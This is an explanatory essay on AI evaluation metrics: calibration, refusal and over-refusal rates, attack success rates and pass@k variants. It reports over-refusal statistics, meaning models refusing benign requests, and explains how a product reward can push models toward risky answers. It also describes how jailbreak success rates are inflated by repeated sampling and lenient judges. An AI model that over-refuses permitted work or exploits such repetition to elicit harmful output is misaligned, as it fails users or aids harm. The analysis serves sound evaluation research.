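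Reporting a truthful calibration measure alongside accuracy does not always distinguish between models. The honest and pooled models both have an accuracy of 75% and an ATB of 0.000165. ATB is better suited to narrower uses, such as checking whether users can take one model's confidences at face value.

If a benchmark asks the model for both an answer and a confidence, the best single score for ranking models is probably accuracy minus the Brier penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this score to discourage deliberate nonsense. The honest model scores 0.585 and the pooled model 0.5625. The benchmark can also report the split alongside this score as a diagnostic.

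Scale Labs already collects everything needed to calculate this score for Humanity's Last Exam, but readers can't work it out from accuracy and calibration error alone because they also need resolution. The entry with 54.8% accuracy could score anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.40, and the one with 46.5% from about 0.18 to 0.43, so either could be ahead.

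## Refusal rates and attack success rates

A model may be able to answer a question and still decline because answering could do harm. It can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A directive therefore has to specify how bad one error is relative to the other.

Suppose wrongly refusing costs 1 and wrongly complying costs $R$. The reasoning is the same as for tornado warnings: if a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, the model should refuse when

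$$p>\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

With $R=9$ the threshold is 10%, as it was for tornadoes, and with $R=99$ it is 1%.

Many published figures count only one of the two errors. The refusal rate on harmful prompts leaves out wrongful refusals, which amounts to making $R$ infinite. The threshold is then 0, and a model gets the best score by refusing everything. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts a model refuses, leaves out wrongful compliance. That amounts to setting $R$ to 0, so the best score goes to a model that refuses nothing.

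### Two systems and 400 prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Difference between the two rates | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 190 | 30 | 0.80 | 10R + 30 |
| System B | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Always refuse | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Never refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200R |

B has a higher refusal rate on harmful prompts than A, 100% against 95%, but always refusing also scores 100%. Subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts puts A first and gives both always refusing and never refusing a score of 0. In the last column, A is better if $R$ is below 7, and B is better if it is above 7.

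The difference between the rates is the Peirce score, which is equitable but rewards refusing any request whose chance of being harmful is above the base rate. That threshold is 50% on this benchmark. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it falls to 0.1%, which is right only for someone with $R=999$.

Testing on a balanced set of prompts doesn't avoid this problem. In either setting, the score rewards refusing any prompt that is more common among harmful requests than among benign ones. A prompt that is three times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones has a 75% chance of being harmful on the balanced benchmark, but only a 0.3% chance in traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A developer with $R=99$ would want the model to answer it, but a model that refused it would score better.

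The alternative is to state $R$ and the base rate $b$ and calculate the cost directly. If $h$ is the share of harmful requests a system refuses and $f$ the share of benign ones, two systems cost the same when

$$R=\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{f_B-f_A}{h_B-h_A}.$$

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, A is better than B until $R$ reaches about 7,000. But A is worse than a system that never refuses if $R$ is below about 158, because A refuses 15% of harmless requests, which make up 99.9% of the total.

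### Over-refusal benchmarks

That last calculation assumes that the benign prompts resemble ordinary requests, but over-refusal benchmarks deliberately use benign prompts that don't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the benchmark XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign. A model that refuses 15% of these prompts may refuse very few everyday requests, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how many users a model will annoy.

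Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models, using other language models to label the responses. These are five of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
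| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek ranks first on over-refusal rate alone, and Falcon ranks first on unsafe-answer rate alone. If harmful and benign requests are equally common, Qwen has the lowest expected loss for any $R$ between about 0.02 and 54. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the range is about 18 to 54,000. These ranges are wide enough that few people would need an exact $R$ to choose among the five models.

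Airavata refuses far more benign prompts than the others and still gives many unsafe answers, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety. Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing benign prompts and answering unsafely, and they conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is a little strong for 21 models, since a true correlation from about −0.46 to 0.41 would fit the data. The low correlation also doesn't mean that a developer can make a given model more cautious without making it refuse more benign prompts. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and this can hide a trade-off within each model.

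A single over-refusal rate also hides which people the refusals affect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates, for harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its developer interface (API) with no standing instructions, and again with the instructions it uses on its consumer site, Claude.ai. Anthropic counts a response as "harmless" if it doesn't facilitate the requested harm, whether or not the model refuses.

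| | Harmless, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 ranks best on over-refusal and worst on harmlessness. Compared with Fable 5, it gives about 2.3 more harmful responses per 100 harmful prompts and 0.01 fewer refusals per 100 benign ones. Even if only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, Fable 5 would be the better choice for anyone with $R$ above about 4. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 is the better choice because it refuses less and the two are practically tied on harmlessness.

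The same method puts a price on the Claude.ai instructions. For Fable 5.1, they prevent 4.86 harmful responses per 100 harmful prompts and add 0.34 refusals per 100 benign ones. At 1 harmful request in 1,000, that is worthwhile if $R$ is above about 70. (Anthropic's test prompts aren't a sample of its traffic, so these break-even points are rough.)

OpenAI's headline figure, the "safe completion rate" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is more one-sided. It is the share of responses and actions that the company's policies don't prohibit, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI called nearly the same check "not_unsafe", which describes it better. A separate chart compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects. That chart is more informative than the headline rate because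 improving in both respects means a lower cost at every $R$, at least on those prompts.

Developers choose a trade-off between the errors but rarely put a number on it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it described the model's safeguards as conservative and said that they triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Working out the $R$ behind that decision would also require an estimate of how many harmful requests the looser safeguards let through.

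Refusals can distort capability scores as well. Fable 5 passed some queries on sensitive topics to an older model, Opus 4.8, and testers had to decide whether to count that model's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted them, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Scores that include the older model's answers suit customers who will use the product as sold, but counting refusals as failures understates Fable 5's knowledge.

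### What a yes-or-no label misses

All these rates depend on somebody, or some program, deciding what a response is. The simplest method is keyword matching, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't assist" and as compliance if it doesn't. It can fail in either direction:

| Response to a harmful request | Keyword label | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text with no refusal phrase | Complied | None |
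| A refusal in unfamiliar words | Complied | None |
| A safe, general overview | Complied | Little or none |
| An apology followed by dangerous detail | Refused | Possibly serious |

Refusals with unfamiliar wording are probably becoming more common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A list of phrases drawn from older models would therefore miss refusals by newer ones, making them look both less safe and less prone to over-refusal than they are. The original OR-Bench detector also works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* adds French and German phrases taken from models' own refusals.

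A language model can replace the keyword list as the judge, but researchers must still decide how to score partial help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) likewise adds partial refusals to full ones. Under such a rule, a reply that withholds one risky detail can receive the same penalty as one that ends the conversation. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) separates these cases on a five-point scale. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative scores 2, and one that refuses even safe neighbouring requests or scolds the user scores 5.

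Fable 5.1's results on the API show how much can depend on this. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. A keyword list would probably count that reply as a refusal, and a drug charity might consider it exactly right. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively and often counted such replies as harmful, even when they discouraged drug use.

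### Scoring safe completions

OpenAI's researchers tried to train models to give partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts from a weakness of o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture, o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous.

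Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the output instead of guessing the user's intention. For safety-related prompts, one grader gives the response a helpfulness score $h$ and another a safety score $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. Suppose a complete answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The overview's combined score is 0.6 and the complete answer's is 0.4. A refusal with no helpfulness scores 0, so a model can no longer score well by always refusing.

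The product can also reward risking a severe violation when the model is unsure what the safety grader will decide. Suppose a complete answer has probability $p$ of being a severe violation, which earns 0, and otherwise earns 1. Its expected reward is $1-p$, so it beats a safe alternative worth $h$ whenever $p$ is below $1-h$. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by risking the complete answer up to a 40% chance of a severe violation if the alternative is worth 0.6, and up to 90% if it is worth 0.1. The incentive to take risks is strongest where the model has little safe help to offer, because a severe violation never scores worse than a useless refusal.

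This may matter less in practice than in theory. A model can predict whether its own text breaks a written policy better than it can infer a stranger's motives, and a considerate refusal earns some reward for helpfulness. But for requests where a mistake could be catastrophic, a reward that can be negative would match the cost rule better.

To evaluate the method, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They labelled each response safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal, for instance) to 4 (a full answer). Averaging helpfulness over only the safe responses is a reasonable way to describe them, but the average can rise when a model becomes less safe. A model that gives 80 full answers and 20 bare refusals, all safe, averages 3.4. If the 20 refusals become unsafe answers, they are excluded and the average rises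 to 4. Yuan and colleagues also publish the safety rate, which in this example would fall from 100% to 80%.

GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, and it was also more helpful. Those two models differ in many ways, so a controlled pair that differed only in safety training is better evidence for the effect of safe-completion training. In that pair, the training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on the rest. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, but part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. In a more independent check, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's responses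 safe and 87% of the old one's.

The study also graded how harmful the unsafe responses were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A yes-or-no safety label would count all unsafe responses equally.

### When attack success rates are comparable

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. Developers want their models to have a low rate, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0. Researchers presenting a new attack want a high rate, which they can raise without improving the attack by allowing more tries, using milder requests or choosing a more lenient judge.

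*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately.

One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack got 392 responses to each request, and a separate scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival got only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, at least one will appear in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, since the first measures success over 392 tries and the second measures success on a single try.

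Chouldechova and colleagues then tested what the extra tries contributed. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests from two Llama 2 models, under each of 49 settings that control how random the output is. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the output became more random.

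An extreme case shows how both can be true. If 20 requests always produce a harmful response and 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. If each of the 100 requests instead has a 20% chance of producing one on every try, the success rate rises from 20% with one try to nearly 100% with 49. More randomness moved the models part of the way from the first pattern towards the second.

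They also checked whether elaborate attacks beat simply repeating the request. They sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from a Llama 2 model at a very random setting, and at least one response counted as a successful attack for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with a similar number of tries had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on that model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but a new attack should at least have to beat repetition with the same number of tries.

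The earlier study presented those 160 requests as violations of companies' usage policies, but one asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues consider one of the ten requests in the political category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A developer who lowers the attack success rate on such a set may be training a model to refuse legitimate questions, and the lower rate will count as an improvement in safety.

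### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes can create a difference between equally safe systems. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $u$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha+u(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that on the first system the judge counts 76% of successful attacks ($t=0.76$) and 16% of failed ones ($u=0.16$) as successes. On the second, the rates are $t=0.90$ and $u=0.30$. The judge's errors therefore lower the measured rate for one system and raise it for the other, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

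If researchers check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system, they can correct the bias by subtracting $u$ from the measured rate and dividing by $t-u$. This gives 50% for both systems. The check becomes more important as models get safer. If the true rate is 1% and the judge has $t=0.90$ and $u=0.02$, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the recorded successes are mistakes.

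In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three judges directly. They tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. The judges were keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 model that followed published scoring instructions. The Qwen3 judge decides whether a response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r=1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the published formula is

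$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8},$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. This deals with incoherent replies, which should get low ratings. It doesn't fully deal with an apology followed by dangerous detail, because that scores 0 if the judge considers it a refusal.

One kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. For another attack, however, the classifier was stricter than Qwen3, with a success rate of 0% compared with 37.3%.

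Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unaltered, 100 times each. With one response per request, no judge had found any successes. With 100, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition uncovered some harmful responses, but keyword matching overstated how many requests produced them.

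The number of tries allowed could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but trailed it by 16% to 66% when both were limited to five responses. The change also narrowed the first attack's search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The models are small and mostly old. Nguyen and colleagues also had no independent human labels for the responses, so the study can't establish how often each judge is wrong. It is still strong evidence that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's rule and the number of tries. OpenAI gives some of this context for GPT-6 Astra by plotting how often the model withstands every attack at each number of allowed attempts.

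### Similar names, different rewards

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 along with the definitions of their metrics. Several metrics that sound alike reward quite different behaviour:

| Metric | Benchmark | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | SafetyPrompts | Refusing harmful requests |
| Over-refusal rate (lower is better) | OR-Bench | Answering safe requests |
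| Wise refusal rate | T3 | Abstaining when uncertain |
| Compliance rate | MedSafetyBench | Complying with professional ethics |

A model that always refuses would get a perfect score on SafetyPrompts and the worst possible score on OR-Bench. T3's metric measures abstention, so a model could score well on it and still help with harmful requests whenever it was sure of the answer.

Benchmarks also define attack success rates differently. Some count every success, some count repeated successes by the same strategy only once, and others grade severity. If one system fails 50 times to a single strategy and another fails once to each of 10 strategies, the second does better on the raw count but worse on the count of distinct strategies. "Safety score" can mean that a model never leaked forbidden information, or it can mean a weighted average of medical safety ratings. Solanke argues from examples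 like these without counting such conflicts across the catalogue, so it isn't clear how widespread they are.

One benchmark in the catalogue, NESSiE, combines both errors in one metric. It pairs a task in which the model must withhold information with one in which it must provide it, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always refuses scores 0, as does one that always answers. If the 400 prompts in the worked example formed 200 such pairs, System A would score between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on how many of its errors fell in the same pair, and System B would score 0.50. The metric isn't quite equitable, because a system that refused at random half the time would score 0.25 on average.

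## Pass@k and other scores for repeated attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Researchers use it mainly for programming and mathematics, where software can check each attempt. An attack success rate over repeated tries is the same metric, with a harmful response counted as a success. If a system succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its score on that task is

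$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied pass@k to Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems when given one attempt at each, and 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each.

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they estimate the score from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeed. Putting $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives a score that is too low on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the score less than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the true chance of success is 10%, pass@10 is 0.65, but this estimate averages about 0.57 with 20 attempts.

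Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead calculate what share of all the possible sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, contain at least one success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose 2 of 20 attempts succeed and $k$ is 10. A random sample of 10 attempts misses both successes with probability 10/20 × 9/19 = 0.24, so the estimate is 0.76. The naive formula gives $1 - (1 - 2/20)^{10} = 0.65$. The better estimator is right on average, but it needs at least $k$ attempts at each task.

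With $k=1$, pass@k reduces to average accuracy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, too often report pass@1 from a single run or omit the number of runs.

### Why pass@k rewards hedging

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a question. Under pass@1, its best strategy is to always give the first answer, which has an expected score of 0.6.

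Under pass@2, repeating that answer wastes the second attempt. Let $p_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ is right and $q_i$ the probability that the model gives it on each independent attempt. The expected score is

$$\sum_i p_i\bigl[1-(1-q_i)^2\bigr].$$

Giving answer $i$ slightly more often raises the score at a rate of $2p_i(1-q_i)$. At the best mixture this rate is equal for every answer in use, so

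$$0.6\,(1-q_1)=0.3\,(1-q_2),$$

which makes $q_1$ two-thirds and $q_2$ one-third. The third answer isn't worth including, because its rate is 0.2 and the other two have a rate of 0.4. This mixture scores 0.70 under pass@2, compared with 0.60 for always giving the first answer.

The score rewards hedging more as the number of attempts increases. With $k=10$, the highest-scoring mixture of answers is about 39%, 35% and 26%, so to maximise its score, the model would answer almost as if it didn't know which answer was most likely.

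If the model can coordinate its attempts, it does even better by giving the first answer once and the second once, for an expected pass@2 of 0.90. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies this version of the metric, in which a system chooses all $k$ answers together. An auditor therefore has to check whether a benchmark requires independent attempts.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, prove under some assumptions that the most confidence a model should place in any one answer falls as the number of attempts grows. They also trained a Llama model to answer mathematics problems directly, using the standard method that makes the correct answers in the training data more probable. These were its scores on 500 new problems:

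| Passes through the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

A developer would keep the last version if they looked only at pass@1, but the first if they looked only at pass@256. The model had become more likely to give its most common answers, many of which were wrong, so extra attempts tended to repeat the same mistakes.

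Developers can also hedge without retraining by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Hedging is useful when there is a way to pick out the right answer afterwards, such as software tests or a proof checker, but not when a user sees only one answer. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, and 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the model's highest average log-probability. Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

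The same question arises when researchers train models to raise pass@k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds rephrased questions to the training of small models to make their solutions more varied, and evaluates the results by pass@k up to $k=32$. Raising pass@k is a sensible goal if a checker will pick out the correct solutions. But *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a training step that raises pass@k can lower pass@1. Pass@k gives more weight to hard prompts, and changes that help with those can make the model worse at easy ones.

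### What an improvement earns

Pass@k is monotone, since making a system more reliable at one task never lowers its score. However, the reward for an improvement depends heavily on where it starts:

| Change in the chance of success on one task | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

A developer optimising pass@10 has almost no reason to turn a system that solves each task on half of its attempts into one that always succeeds. A system with a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt scores 0.65 on pass@10, which is higher than the 0.60 scored by a system that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Few users without a way to check the answers would prefer the first system.

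Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Someone who guesses uniformly among 30 answers is right 3% of the time with one attempt, but has a pass@100 of 97%. If attempts can be coordinated, trying each answer once gives a perfect score at $k=30$. A benchmark that reports pass@k should therefore also report the guesser's score at the same $k$.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that a Qwen model with seven billion parameters reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. They argue that a score like this reflects chance more than reasoning.

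### Coverage at each level of reliability

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If a system succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts on exactly 40 of 100 tasks, its Cover@0.8 is 40%.

They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this coverage over every reliability level. Writing $G(\tau)$ for Cover@τ,

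$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

To see why, take one task with success probability $p$. Its coverage is 1 for every $\tau$ up to $p$ and 0 above that, so the integral adds up the weights from 0 to $p$, which gives $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging over tasks gives the result.

With $k=1$, all reliability levels have equal weight. With $k=10$, levels below 20% have 89% of the weight, and with $k=100$, levels below 1% have 63%. A high pass@100 therefore mostly means that a system solves many tasks at least occasionally.

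To test whether this matters for rankings, Dragoi and colleagues trained the Qwen model with five reinforcement learning methods. One of their tests trained it on two kinds of algebra problem and then gave it integration problems:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
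| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unusual solutions | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% |

GRPO, a widely used method, ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third on Cover@0.8. On Cover@0.8, KL-Cov, a method that keeps a model from settling on too few kinds of answer, scores almost eight points higher than GRPO. On a second benchmark, KL-Cov ranks first on all three metrics, and only the order of the other methods changes between metrics.

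Cover@τ is also flawed, because it only rewards crossing the threshold. Under Cover@0.2, raising a task's success rate from 19% to 20% earns full credit for the task, so raising it further to 100% adds nothing. The score therefore rewards spreading attempts over as many answers as possible, provided each gets at least a fraction $\tau$ of the attempts. At $\tau=0.2$ a model can hedge over five answers, but a threshold above one half leaves room for only one. The threshold also has to be higher than the success rate of guessing. A model that guesses uniformly among 30 answers scores 100% on Cover@0.03 and 0% on Cover@0.04.

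### Requiring every attempt to succeed

A customer who asks an agent to change a flight doesn't benefit if it would have succeeded on another try. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. For one task this is $p^k$, and the unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of only 43%.

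Pass^k is also a weighted average of coverage, but its weights are $k\tau^{k-1}$, the mirror image of those for pass@k. With $k=10$, levels above 80% have 89% of the weight. Raising the success rate on a task from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.65 to that task's score, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.001. Pass^k suits tasks where a system has to succeed every time, but it barely rises with early progress on hard tasks.

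The table compares the scores on the earlier question, where the model believed its three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Expected score | Always the first answer | First two answers, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pass^2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Cover@0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |

Publishing pass@k and pass^k together shows how consistent a system is. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both for three attempts. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent's was 11%.

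*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports both scores for 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. It counts a trial as a failure if the connection to the model breaks or the test doesn't run properly. These faults have little effect on pass@20, but if they spoil 1% of trials at random, even a perfect agent has an expected pass^20 of 82%.

For pass^k, the naive formula errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the score. With 10 successes in 20 trials, raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 0.031, while the unbiased estimate is 0.016.

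### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with an estimate of the average chance of success and a statement of its uncertainty. In *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), they start by assuming that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then update on the results. After $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate for a task is

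$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

For 2 successes in 20 attempts, this estimate is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If all systems have the same number of attempts, averaging these estimates always ranks them in the same order as average accuracy. The best response is therefore the same as for pass@1, but this method also reports uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when the uncertainty is too large to separate two systems.

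They simulated 11 systems answering 30 questions. Two of the systems had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts at every question, ranking by average accuracy put these two in the right order 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts. In a comparison of 20 real models on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest, 80 attempts per question separated the models into only 11 distinct ranks.

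Average accuracy also produced a stable ranking after fewer attempts than pass@k. For 11 models on another contest, its ranking matched the final one after 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. But the final ranking was based on average accuracy, so the test favoured that metric. Pass@k measures something else, so its correct ranking may be different. These results are a good reason to use average accuracy to measure how often a system succeeds, but they don't help someone who has a checker and can make ten attempts.

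The uncertainty estimates account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of questions, so another contest of 30 problems could still produce a different ranking. The method works with any set of weights for different kinds of response, so an evaluator could use it to add uncertainty estimates to the penalised score for models that may abstain.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what models can solve?

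Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when software confirms that a final answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Many have tried to find out by measuring pass@k with a large $k$ before and after training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't give models new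 ways of reasoning and often narrows the range of problems they can solve.

They also checked whether the original models were guessing. For the hardest school problems that each model had solved, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They found the same reversal in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result.

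Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a symbol-rewriting puzzle, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rewriting steps into one valid shortcut.

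They repeated the experiment with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. The same model before reinforcement learning rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. In both experiments, though, the problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit within a length limit. The trained models' shortcuts were new, but the original models might have solved some of the problems step by step if the limit had been higher.

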